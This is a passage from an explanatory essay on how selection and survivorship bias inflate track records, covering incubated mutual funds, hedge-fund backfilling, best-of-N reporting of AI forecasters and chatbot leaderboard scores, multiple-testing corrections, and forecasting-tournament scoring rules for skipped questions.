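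Incubation also changes which risks are worth taking. The unskilled manager in the section on choosing questions made many small gains and risked a rare disaster, because his clients would see every year's results. A company whose failures stay private has reason to prefer funds that usually lose a little and occasionally win a lot. Suppose a fund has a 10% chance of beating the market by 90 percentage points and a 90% chance of trailing it by 10. On average it only matches the market, but a company that starts ten such funds, each with different investments, has a 65% chance of getting at least one 90-point win to advertise.

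Gibson and Finke (2014), in *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds*, looked for signs of this in 1,698 American funds. They counted a fund as incubated if it got its ticker, the code that investors use to look it up, at least a year after it started. By this definition, 23% of the funds had been incubated. Incubated funds attracted more money when they opened if their returns were more skewed towards rare large gains. On average, their returns fell by about a third after opening, but these figures weren't adjusted for how the market did in each period. In an earlier study they cite, the average incubated fund was 3.58 points ahead of the market while private and 4.23 points behind it once public.

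Companies also open incubated funds that performed poorly in private. In *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, Shirley and Stark (2016) identified 817 incubated funds that opened to the public between 1999 and 2014. While private, 354 of them (43%) had done worse than the average fund of the same type. If companies had chosen at random, about half would have, so on this measure the selection was fairly weak. Companies tended to open the poor performers when investors were putting a lot of money into that type of fund. A client therefore can't tell how much to discount a fund's record just from knowing that it was incubated.

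A company can also benefit from a lucky fund without hiding the others. The University of Michigan's *Mutual fund investors* describes companies that run many funds with very different strategies, so that one is likely to become a star fund by chance. The star fund then attracts customers to the company's other funds. According to the paper, the companies that do this usually have poor investment abilities.

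An analyst can remove the bias from a database by leaving out the early part of each fund's history. Evans eliminated it by leaving out either returns from before a fund had its ticker or the returns of very young funds, but found that leaving out small funds wasn't enough.

### Hedge funds that fill in or change their history

Hedge funds, which mostly serve institutions and wealthy people, have more freedom over their records. Liang (2010), in *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead*, points out that they report to databases voluntarily and that researchers using different databases have reached conflicting estimates of survivorship bias. A hedge fund may stop reporting because it has failed or because it has all the clients it wants, so an analyst can't assume that every missing fund did badly.

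Voluntary reporting also allows backfilling, in which a fund waits until it has some good results, then joins a database and supplies its earlier returns. Funds with poor early results never join. LeCompte's *The Outperformance of (Truly) New Hedge Funds* summarises a study in which Aggarwal and Jorion examined 923 hedge funds from 1996 to 2006 and estimated that backfilling overstates performance by about 5% a year. That is several times the survivorship bias in mutual funds.

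Even with backfilled returns excluded, new hedge funds beat funds with a similar style by 4.31% in their first year, but the advantage fell to 0.38% after the second year. A new fund's good results may therefore be real but still predict its later results poorly.

Some funds also change returns they have already reported. Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield's *Change You Can Believe In?* compared copies of hedge-fund databases saved at different times between 2007 and 2011, and found that funds routinely revised their past returns. Some revisions may have corrected honest mistakes, but funds that revised their returns later did worse than funds that never had. A client with only the latest copy of a database couldn't tell which funds had made revisions, and so would miss this sign of worse performance to come.

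### Closed funds that were only unlucky

Including closed funds gives the right average return for investors, but it can make fund managers look less skilled than they are. *Reverse Survivorship Bias* (Linnainmaa, 2010) explains that companies close funds after bad results, which are partly due to bad luck. If an unlucky fund had stayed open, its luck would probably have been closer to average in later years, and its record would have improved. Lucky funds stay open, so their luck has time to even out.

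An analyst who calculates each fund's yearly average and then averages the 800 results gets −0.8 points, although every manager's true skill is zero. The result is negative because the 200 funds that closed after two years averaged −10 each, and they count as much as funds that ran for three years. Giving every year equal weight avoids the problem, but it doesn't estimate each manager's skill.

The general formula is:

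expected value of a fund's average return = true skill + cov(1/T, total luck)

Here returns are relative to the market and adjusted for risk, T is the number of months the fund runs, and cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be high while the other is low. Unlucky funds close early, so their 1/T is high and their total luck is low. This makes the covariance negative, so the average fund's record understates its manager's skill.

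Linnainmaa estimated the size of the effect from 2,599 American mutual funds that started in 1984 or later. He built a model in which investors gradually learn how good each fund is and leave the ones they lose faith in, and fitted it to the real funds' returns and closures. The average fund had trailed the market by 0.71 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk, but the managers' true average in the model was +0.05. The difference, 0.76 points, rose to about 0.85 with more elaborate risk adjustments. This bias is roughly as large as ordinary survivorship bias and runs in the opposite direction.

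The direction of this bias follows from the formula, but the number of skilled managers it hides is much less certain. In the 2010 version of the paper, with the most elaborate risk adjustment, practically no managers could beat the market by more than 2 percentage points a year after fees. The version published in 2013 put the share at about 12%. In both versions, most managers do worse than the market after fees, but they are better than their records suggest.

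The two biases matter for different decisions. A client estimating the return of a typical fund should use a complete database and needn't worry about the reverse bias. A client thinking of hiring a manager whose last fund closed after a bad run should expect better results than that fund's record shows. The same applies to an AI adviser whose developer withdrew it after a run of bad predictions.

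### Back-tests of AI investing strategies

Developers of AI investing strategies often test them on past share prices, which is called back-testing. They have to choose which companies' shares to include, and companies, like funds, can disappear. Suppose the share prices of 100 companies fall by half. Afterwards, 50 companies' shares double in price and the other 50 companies go bankrupt. A strategy of buying after the fall makes no profit on average. But if a developer tests it only on companies that still exist, the strategy appears to double the investor's money every time.

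Researchers had reported that strategies in which a language model decides when to buy and sell could beat the market, but most had tested them on a few companies over short periods. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) argued that survivorship bias and the selective use of data had inflated these results. They built a testing system called FINSABER and ran the strategies on more than 100 shares over two decades.

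Most of the reported advantage disappeared in these wider tests. The strategies were too cautious when the market was rising, so they did worse than holding the shares, and too aggressive when it was falling, so they made heavy losses. The language models may also have had an unfair advantage, because their training data could have included news of which companies later did well. The results apply only to strategies and models available by 2025. Newer ones may do better, but a developer who claims this should test them on companies chosen without regard to how those companies later fared.

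## Many AI systems entered, the best one reported

In an afternoon, a developer of AI forecasters can run a hundred versions of a system on the same questions, score them all, and publish only the best score. This is best-of-N reporting, where N is the number of versions. Fund companies do the same through private testing, but it takes them years. The system did achieve the published score, but partly by luck. How much luck contributed depends on N, which the reader usually doesn't know.

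### How far the best of N lies above the average

Versions that guess at random on 100 yes/no questions get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of them score between 45 and 55. The best of ten will typically get about 58 right, the best of 100 about 62 or 63, and the best of 1,000 about 66.

These figures come from a general formula. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N equal and independent systems is expected to lie this many standard deviations above their average:

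expected best = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The formula multiplies each possible score x by the chance that one of the N systems scores x while the other N − 1 score less, then adds up the results. The total is 0.56 for two systems, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so much of the gain comes from the first few systems.

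Copies of one AI system aren't independent, because they share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. If the scores of any two copies have a correlation of r, each score can be written as a part that all the copies share plus a part of its own:

score = √r × shared part + √(1 − r) × own part

Picking the best copy doesn't change the part they all share, so the gain comes only from the parts that differ between copies. The figures above are therefore multiplied by √(1 − r).

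| Correlation between systems | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Even with a correlation as high as 0.75 between copies, the best of 100 still gains 1.25 standard deviations, or about six extra right answers in the guessing example. Longer tests do more to reduce the gain in percentage points. On 10,000 questions, the best of 100 independent guessers would get only about 51.25% right.

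Short records are much more vulnerable. Ten correct yes/no answers from a single adviser, on questions fixed beforehand, favoured skill by 357 to 1. But if a developer runs 100 instances that only guess, there is a 9% chance that at least one gets all ten right, and with 1,000 instances the chance is 62%. If the instances are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, at least one will almost certainly get all ten right with either number of instances. The ratio therefore drops to about 11 to 1 for 100 instances and 1.6 to 1 for 1,000.

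The best of N can still be a good choice when the systems differ in skill. The trouble is that its score exaggerates how good it is. If both skill and luck follow bell curves,

expected true advantage = observed advantage × skill variance ÷ (skill variance + luck variance)

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Say that skill spreads the scores of 100 systems with a standard deviation of 3 points and luck adds a standard deviation of 4, for a total of 5. The winner will appear to be about 12.5 points better than average, but its true advantage will be about 4.5. A client should prefer it to the other 99, and should expect most of its lead to vanish on new questions.

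### Averaging many instances

Running many instances is often a good idea, and nobody needs to object if the developer combines their forecasts by a rule set beforehand. For squared error, the benefit of averaging follows from an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

If three instances give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average about 0.097. Their average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The squared error of the average forecast is never higher than the average squared error of the instances, but averaging can't remove mistakes that all the instances share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, averaging 100 instances removes only about a quarter of the variance.

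A client can act on the average forecast of 100 instances because it is available before the event, whereas the best instance can only be identified afterwards. The developer still has to set the rule for which instances count and how to combine them before the outcome is known, because trying 100 ways of averaging and reporting the most successful is also best-of-N reporting.

Metaculus followed a sound procedure in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, or bots. The tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters (the Pros) answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros had not answered, then combined their forecasts on the 99 that the Pros had. A bot could make the team by being lucky on the first set of questions, but that luck couldn't raise the team's score on the second. The team trailed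 the Pros by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead.

Metaculus also tried other team sizes. The top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and the team of four did best. Calling four the ideal size would have been another case of picking a winner from many trials, and Metaculus explicitly declined to do so because the differences were too noisy.

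Choosing a team's members by their performance on separate questions still matters, because bad forecasters lower the average. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the top ten bots in the following tournament trailed the Pros by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

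The best-known dispute about best-of-N reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let some developers test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4. The researchers estimated from simulations that testing ten variants could raise the best score by about 100 points.

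They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings 17 points apart. A single pair allows only a very rough estimate, but it suggests that luck alone gives ratings a standard deviation of about 15 points. The best of 27 identical variants would then gain about 30 points, which corresponds to winning 54% of contests instead of 50%. That is enough to overtake several rivals on a crowded leaderboard, but most of the 100 points must come from real differences between the variants.

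LMArena made a similar point in its reply, comparing the simulation to a complaint that a star basketball player's shooting record is unfair because he comes from a league of many players. If one variant really is better, publishing its score doesn't mislead anyone about it. LMArena also said that one developer's choice to submit more tests than another didn't make the site unfair.

The basketball comparison applies to skill but not to luck, and the 17-point gap between identical copies shows that luck affected the scores. The simplest fix is to choose a variant using one set of votes and rate it using only later votes. Even then, a developer that can test 27 variants will on average end up with a better model for the Arena's voters than one that can test only one. That model won't necessarily be better for other users.

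In April 2025, LMArena promised to update its rules after Meta advertised the rating of an unreleased version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version the public could download ranked far lower. Tying each score to a model people can use prevents that confusion, but readers would still need to know how many variants the developer had tried.

### The Metaculus Cup

The same question about numbers applies to the AI successes in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. According to Hindustan Times, a bot by Jeffrey Liang came first, Mantic's came second and FutureSearch's came fifth. Liang, a Texan, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15m between them.

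Taking three of the top five places is impressive if few of the contenders were AIs, but ordinary if half of them were. Hindustan Times mentions hundreds of entrants but doesn't say how many were AIs. The figure of 274 bots is for the separate bot tournament. The following table shows how much the missing number matters, assuming all the serious contenders, human or AI, were equally good.

| Share of serious contenders that were bots | Chance that bots take at least three of the top five places |
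|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% |

The result shows that the best bots can compete with good human forecasters on questions a few months ahead. It is much weaker evidence about the average bot, or about the best humans, who may not have entered. In the summer bot tournament, where Metaculus recruited the human opponents, Wilson found that four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. They did so even though the bots had far more chances to produce a lucky winner.

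Repeated success is better evidence than a single win. Astral Codex Ten noted that two humans and two bots from the spring Cup's top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. If 500 equally skilled entrants had competed both times, the chance of at least four repeats would have been about 1 in 60,000. But many people who enter such contests answer only a few questions and have no hope of placing. With 50 real contenders, the chance rises to about 10%. The two bots, Mantic's and one called laertes, went on to take the top two places. Anyone could have picked them out from the spring results, so their summer success owes less to selection than a first win would.

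Preseen's bot, by contrast, fell from third in the spring Cup, behind two humans, to about 40th in the summer standings when Astral Codex Ten looked at them. The drop doesn't prove that the third place was luck. The summer contest was still going on, and the Cup has only about fifty questions, so a good forecaster can easily have a poor season. But someone who hears only about the third place will expect too much of the bot.

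A developer can choose which bot to talk about as well as which season. Preseen entered two bots in Metaculus's spring bot tournament, and they finished second and fifth. It also won Market Pulse, a finance contest on the same site, ahead of every human. These results are decent evidence that Preseen builds good forecasters. To judge how good, a client would need the results of every bot the company entered in every contest. A limit on entries would reduce each developer's chances of a lucky result, but it wouldn't reduce the number of developers.

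Bots can enter the Cup but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026), so their reward for doing well is mainly reputation. That reputation can be valuable. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reported that Mantic announced the funding less than two weeks after coming second. Its chief executive, Toby Shevlane, illustrated the bot's strengths with two questions. The bot was less confident than the humans, who were very confident, that a new Shakira song wouldn't overtake an old one in the American charts. It also gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election a 40% chance when the consensus was about 30%. The second forecast was better than the consensus, with a squared error of 0.36 against 0.49. But any bot that sometimes disagrees with the crowd will have a few examples like these by the end of a season, along with cases in which the crowd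 was right.

A forecaster who works with Preseen was more cautious. Writing in Telling the Future (2026) during the summer Cup, he called such placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

### Turning $35 into $1.94m

Hürriyet Daily News identifies the Preseen cofounder behind the $1.94m on Kalshi as Theo Summer and reports that he used AI tools. His return, equivalent to nearly sixteen doublings in a row, is the sixth highest in Kalshi's history. For fair bets to produce six returns that large, about a third of a million people would have had to keep staking everything until they went broke or reached the same multiple. It seems unlikely that so many people gambled that recklessly.

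Skill is the better explanation, but the size of the return doesn't measure how much skill. We don't know how many people tried something similar with AI tools and lost their money, or how many separate bets Summer made. Sixteen large wins could be a lucky streak, while a small average profit on thousands of unrelated bets would be very hard to achieve by chance. Astral Codex Ten describes AIs betting on hundreds of markets a week, which would fit the second case, but it doesn't list Summer's trades.

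Summer told the blog that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. This is plausible, since a trader can make only so much from a market's mistakes. It also means that nobody should expect a similar second run to settle the matter, and that the first is a poor guide to what a new client would earn.

FutureSearch's results on Kalshi are much more modest. Its portfolio, initially worth $100,000, gained 6% between June and September, according to Hindustan Times. An unskilled trader could easily gain that much in three months, and we can't tell from the figure whether the company had tried other portfolios. FutureSearch also told Astral Codex Ten that it was beating the stock market by 25%. The blog's author heard that story and Summer's around the time of a prediction-market conference. Founders whose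 bots had lost money would have had less reason to mention their results.

### When the winner isn't one of the best

The winner of a large forecasting tournament can be much less skilled than the best forecasters in it, as Aldous (2021) shows in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. He simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant had a fixed error and, on each question, stated the true probability plus or minus that error, at random. The errors ranged evenly from zero for the best contestant to nearly 30 percentage points for the worst. The contestant with the lowest total squared error between forecasts and outcomes won.

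When two contestants were compared, the more accurate one usually won. A contestant with an error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time, and beat one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. But when all 300 competed, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

The most accurate contestants give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. The moderately inaccurate ones give probabilities scattered around the true ones. Most of them score worse as a result, but a few happen to err in the direction of what occurs, and one of those few wins.

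In a simpler case, suppose the true probability is 50% on all 100 questions. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, and has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With twenty such people in the contest, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster.

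The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous gave even the best contestant a typical error of 10 or 15 points, better forecasters became more likely to win than worse ones, though the winners still came from further down the field than he thinks most people would guess. His model also assumes that contestants err independently. In real tournaments people read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so there are fewer independent chances for luck. The superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project, whom the organisers picked for their high scores, stayed accurate in later years. If their first results had been mostly luck, their later scores would have fallen back towards the average.

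Nobody knows how close the leading bots come to the true probabilities, so Aldous's most extreme result may not apply to them, but the mechanism behind it is still relevant. Bots built on the same few language models are likely to give similar forecasts, and a bot whose forecasts differ from the rest has a better chance of finishing first, even if they are no more accurate on average. Shevlane told CNA that avoiding a herd mentality had been one of Mantic's advantages over the humans. That may be a sign of good judgement, but it can also help a bot win a tournament without good judgement.

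### Correcting for the number of trials

Statisticians have several ways to correct for many trials if they know how many were run. Most start from the p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least as good as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers often treat a p-value below 5% as significant. If they test 100 useless systems by that standard, they should expect about five to pass.

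The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a system needs a p-value of 0.05% or lower to count as a success. This keeps the chance of even one false success at 5% or below, whether or not the tests are independent, but it will miss many systems that are only moderately good.

A false discovery rate is a gentler standard. It allows some false successes as long as they are expected to make up no more than a chosen share, such as 5%, of all the successes declared. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with

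5% × k ÷ N

It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at or below this line, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. A middling result passes more easily when there are more strong ones.

Dominus applied these ideas to ForecastBench in August 2026, using the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Dominus redrew each entry's questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the entry's score relative to the market price might vary. At a false discovery rate of 5%, no entry beat the market, and 442 did worse.

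Before the correction, only two entries had intervals entirely on the winning side of the market price: Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017). Another 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, which leaves 90 that might have been equal to it. If all 90 were exactly equal, about two would land on the winning side by chance, so finding two is not surprising.

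Neither entry comes close to passing a correction for 527 tests. The Bonferroni limit is a p-value of 0.000095. Dominus says the analysis can't apply this limit because the smallest p-value it could measure with 2,000 redraws is 0.0005. That hardly matters for these two entries, since even Cassi's p-value is about 40 times the limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit is the same for the best entry and only 0.00019 for the second.

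The answer also depends on which tests are pooled. Dominus analyzed the entries that beat the market separately from those that lost to it. If Dominus had pooled all the results, the hundreds of clear losers would have raised the significance threshold to about 0.04, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would probably have passed. But a 5% false discovery rate on about 440 discoveries allows for about 22 mistakes, and the two winners could easily be among them. Separate analysis is therefore better for finding out whether any entry beats the market.

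Dominus argues that it is still fair to read the two p-values without the correction, because about three weeks earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system and Good Judgment had singled out the superforecasters. The principle is good, since a test of one forecaster chosen in advance is only one test. Both p-values would meet even the 0.025 limit set by a Bonferroni correction for two tests.

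The argument holds up well for the superforecasters, because their reputation predates ForecastBench and nobody chose them for their scores on it. It is much weaker for Cassi. The institute named Cassi's system because it had ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, and the August analysis tested it on largely the same results, which doesn't remove the luck behind that ranking. A clean test would use only questions that resolved after the institute's announcement. Cassi's sixth place among the 173 bots in Metaculus's spring tournament is some independent evidence of skill, though it doesn't show that the system can beat a market.

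The test was also demanding because it compared forecasts with a market price ten days newer than the one ForecastBench supplied. On the published leaderboard, 34 of 273 entries scored above the newer price and 69 above the older one, before adjusting for luck. Failing the correction doesn't prove that all of these entries lack skill. With only 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters would need a very large advantage to stand out among 527 tests.

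Investors use a related correction called the deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado published in 2014. The ordinary Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's average return, above what a safe investment would earn, by the standard deviation of its returns. The deflated version first works out how high the best ratio would be if none of the N strategies tried had any skill:

hurdle = standard deviation of the N Sharpe ratios × expected best of N

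It then asks how likely it is that the strategy's true ratio exceeds this hurdle instead of zero:

deflated ratio = Φ[(S − hurdle) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − aS + (b − 1)S² ÷ 4)]

S is the observed ratio, T is the number of returns, a measures how lopsided the returns are, and b measures how often extreme returns occur. The last two matter because a strategy with frequent small gains and rare large losses can have a high Sharpe ratio until a large loss occurs. For such a strategy, a is negative, which lowers the result when S is above the hurdle.

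A developer who back-tests 100 useless strategies on five years of monthly returns can expect the best to have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.1. If that strategy had been the only one tested, its p-value would be about 0.006. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of tries by setting the hurdle at the best ratio expected from 100 useless strategies. This strategy only just reaches that hurdle, so its deflated ratio is about 50%. The correction works only if the developer reports all 100 tries. If the developer reports only ten, the hurdle drops to about 0.7 and the same strategy looks much better than it is.

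### Solved problems and failed attempts

In mathematics, hidden failures cast less doubt on the claim that a system succeeded. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the FrontierMath tests, has a set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget and a reported five across all attempts, so the success rate is 3% or 7% depending on which attempts are counted.

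A correct proof is still correct no matter how many attempts failed before it, and a mathematician can check it without knowing about them. If all five solutions are correct, AI has solved five problems. Ten correct stock tips are different, because nobody can tell whether they reflect skill without knowing how many other tips were wrong.

But someone who wants to give the system a new problem needs to know how often it succeeds for a given amount of effort. Even if each independent attempt at a problem has only a 3% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one solution. The result of two out of 68 on a fixed budget is therefore more useful to that person than the total of five, which should be reported with the number and cost of all the attempts.

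## Tournament rules that fix the questions in advance

Selective answering becomes much harder when someone else chooses the questions and every adviser gets the same ones. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament this way from 2011 to 2015 as part of its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, describes how five research teams recruited thousands of volunteers to answer about 100 questions a year. Every day, each team sent its forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them against what happened.

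The intelligence services chose the tournament's questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that there were more than 200 in the first two years, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The official measure was the Brier score across all the questions and all the days they were open. A team couldn't improve its score by picking easy questions, and it couldn't edit its old forecasts because the evaluator already had them. It could recruit, train and combine its forecasters however it liked.

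The Good Judgment Project won. Tetlock and colleagues, who worked on it, report that it beat the average of an untrained control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. They also report that its best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because when a question stays open for months, the answer can be fairly obvious for many days near the end. The comparison with the other teams is much more informative, since they faced the same questions on the same days.

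Four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough volunteers, because forecasting took about an hour a week. IARPA compared teams rather than individual volunteers, so people who gave up didn't leave gaps in the record as long as their team carried on with whoever remained.

### Volunteers who skipped questions

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project did not have to answer every question, and they could start forecasting on a question at any time while it was open. The project therefore needed a way to compare people who had forecast on different questions for different lengths of time.

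Its solution was to impute, or fill in, scores for missing forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier analyses in how it scores the project's data. Each forecaster gets a Brier score for every day a question is open. On days before their first forecast, they get the median score of the people who had already made one. Participants recalled that when they skipped a question entirely, the project's own leaderboard likewise gave them the median score of the members of their group who had answered it.

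Suppose a question is open for 100 days. The median forecaster scores 0.20 on each of the first 90 days and 0.02 on each of the last ten, when the answer is nearly certain, for an average of 0.182. A latecomer who joins for the last ten days scores 0.01 on each. Averaged over only those ten days, the latecomer's score would be 0.01, which looks far better than the median forecaster's. If the tournament instead assigns the latecomer the median score for the first 90 days, the latecomer's average is 0.181. That is only 0.001 better than the median forecaster's, because the latecomer was slightly better for only a tenth of the time.

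Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of the project, gets the same result with a different calculation. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the site subtracts the median score from the forecaster's score on the days they were active, then multiplies the difference by the share of days on which they had a forecast. For the latecomer, that is (0.01 − 0.02) × 10%, or −0.001, the same as 0.181 − 0.182. A skipped question counts as zero.

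Forecasters on GJ Open can't delete a forecast or withdraw from a question, so they can't escape a bad score when events make their forecast look wrong. But the Brier score in large type on a user's profile averages only the questions they answered, with no score filled in for those they skipped. GJ Open shows the median forecaster's average for the same questions underneath, and a reader needs both numbers to tell skill from easy questions.

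Karvetski and colleagues also adjust for difficulty by dividing each forecaster's lead over the average on a question by the standard deviation of everyone's scores. They average these scores over the questions a forecaster answered, and rank only people who gave written reasons on at least ten questions. An organiser could instead count every skipped question as zero, which is an average forecaster's score on this scale. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.5 on 20 of 100 questions, and another averages 0.3 on all 100. The first ranks higher if only answered questions count, but if skipped questions count as zero, the first falls to 0.1 and the second stays at 0.3.

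That doesn't prove the second forecaster is better. The first may have skipped questions because they were busy, and might have averaged 0.5 if they had answered them all. Scoring skipped questions as zero assumes the forecaster would have been average on them, which is probably too low for a good forecaster and too high for a bad one.

### How Metaculus changed its rankings

Metaculus learned about these problems by trying several rules on its own users. It wanted a ranking for people who answer a moderate number of questions well, based on its peer score, which compares each forecast with everyone else's on the same question. It first ranked users by their average peer score, but the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky.

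Metaculus then required people to have answered at least 30 questions, and nearly everyone at the top had answered between 30 and 40. When Metaculus raised or lowered the threshold, the winners were always people who had answered one to 20 questions more than the new minimum. Anyone who fell even one question short was left out.

Luck would produce both results. Suppose everyone is equally skilled, with a true average score of zero, and luck makes scores on a single question vary with a standard deviation of 30 points (the winning bot's results in the spring 2026 tournament imply about 32). The standard deviation of an average over n questions is then 30 ÷ √n. The table shows what someone with luck two standard deviations better than average would score under each rule Metaculus tried, including the one it adopted next.

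| Questions answered | Plain average | Minimum of 30 | Zeros added up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +30 | Not ranked | +3 |
| 30 | +11 | +11 | +8.2 |
| 40 | +9.5 | +9.5 | +9.5 |
| 100 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| 300 | +3.5 | +3.5 | +3.5 |

In the last column, anyone who has answered fewer than 40 questions gets imaginary ones, each scored zero, to bring the total to 40. Four lucky answers are then worth very little, and falling one question short of 40 hardly matters. This removes the sudden cut-off, but the table shows that luck still helps most at exactly 40 questions, where a forecaster can reach by luck a score that would take skill to reach over 300. Metaculus nevertheless concluded that the change solved all the problems it had found.

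This version could also penalize good forecasters for joining a question late. A forecaster who joins halfway through gets a peer score of zero for the first half. If they have averaged +20 on 40 questions and are just as good in the second half of a new one, they get +10 for it, and their average falls to 19.76. They would have ranked higher if they had skipped the question.

According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, since 2024 the site has divided the sum of a user's peer scores by the sum of their coverage. Coverage is the share of a question's open time during which the user had a forecast standing. The forecaster above now scores 810 divided by 40.5, or 20, so joining late does not lower their score. The site treats any total coverage below 30 as 30, which affects a user who answers 20 questions from start to finish or 50 for half the time. Lowering the minimum from 40 lets luck affect scores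 slightly more, since a lucky forecaster could now reach +11 instead of +9.5.

### When silence pays

All these rules give a skipped question some value, even those that leave it out of the scoring. An adviser gains by skipping a question when its expected score on that question is worse than that value.

With a plain average, the value is the adviser's own average. If the average over n questions is A, and the next question brings a score of x, the new average is

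A + (x − A) ÷ (n + 1)

Answering another question raises an adviser's average only if its score on that question is above its current average. An adviser averaging +20 should therefore skip a question on which it expects +10, even though a score of +10 would be better than most other people's. Better advisers have reason to skip more questions.

| Ranking | What a skipped question counts as | When silence pays |
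|---|---|---|
| Plain average | The adviser's own average | When it expects to do worse than usual |
| Good Judgment Project leaderboard | The median score | When it expects to do worse than the median |
| GJ Open challenges | Zero, relative to the median | When it expects to do worse than the median |
| Metaculus tournaments | Zero, relative to the other forecasters | When it expects to do worse than the others' average |
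| Metaculus peer medals, coverage below 30 | Zero, relative to the other forecasters | When it expects to do worse than the others' average |
| Metaculus peer medals, coverage above 30 | The adviser's own average | When it expects to do worse than usual |
| Brier score with 50% filled in | 0.25 | Never, if the adviser is calibrated |

The last row follows from the expected Brier score. An adviser who states the true probability p expects a score of p(1 − p), which equals

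0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

A calibrated adviser's expected Brier score (lower is better) can't be above 0.25, the score for saying 50%. If a skipped question is also scored as 0.25, the adviser never loses on average by answering. A miscalibrated adviser still gains on average as long as its forecast is closer to the true probability than 50% is. If the true probability is 60% and the adviser says 90%, it would have done better on average to skip the question, but it can't know that unless it knows it is overconfident.

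Scoring forecasters relative to one another, with zero for skipped questions, gives much weaker protection against cherry-picking. Suppose an adviser expects to score +10 on each of 100 questions and −10 on each of another 100. Its expected total is zero, the same as an average forecaster's, if it answers all 200, but +1,000 if it answers only the first hundred. Both GJ Open and Metaculus tournaments allow this, and GJ Open tells users they "aren't penalized for skipping a question". Choosing which questions to skip does at least take some skill, because the adviser has to predict where it will beat the others.

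An adviser with nothing to add can often do better by copying other forecasters than by staying silent. On Metaculus, the community forecast usually beats most of the individuals in it, so an adviser who expects to do worse than the others can copy it and expect a positive score. Metaculus therefore hides the community forecast at the start of many tournament questions, which gives an adviser with nothing to add a reason to stay silent until the forecast appears and then copy it. Copying makes the adviser's coverage look better but adds no more information than silence.

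Metaculus uses its prizes to encourage people to answer more questions. A tournament entrant's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Someone with 1,000 points who earns another 100 increases their squared score by 21%, so a forecaster who expects to beat the others on extra questions has a strong reason to answer them. But squaring the total makes skipping questions even more attractive to the adviser who expects −10 on half of them.

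Squaring also rewards luck. Ignoring the rule about negative totals,

expected square of the total = (expected total)² + variance of the total

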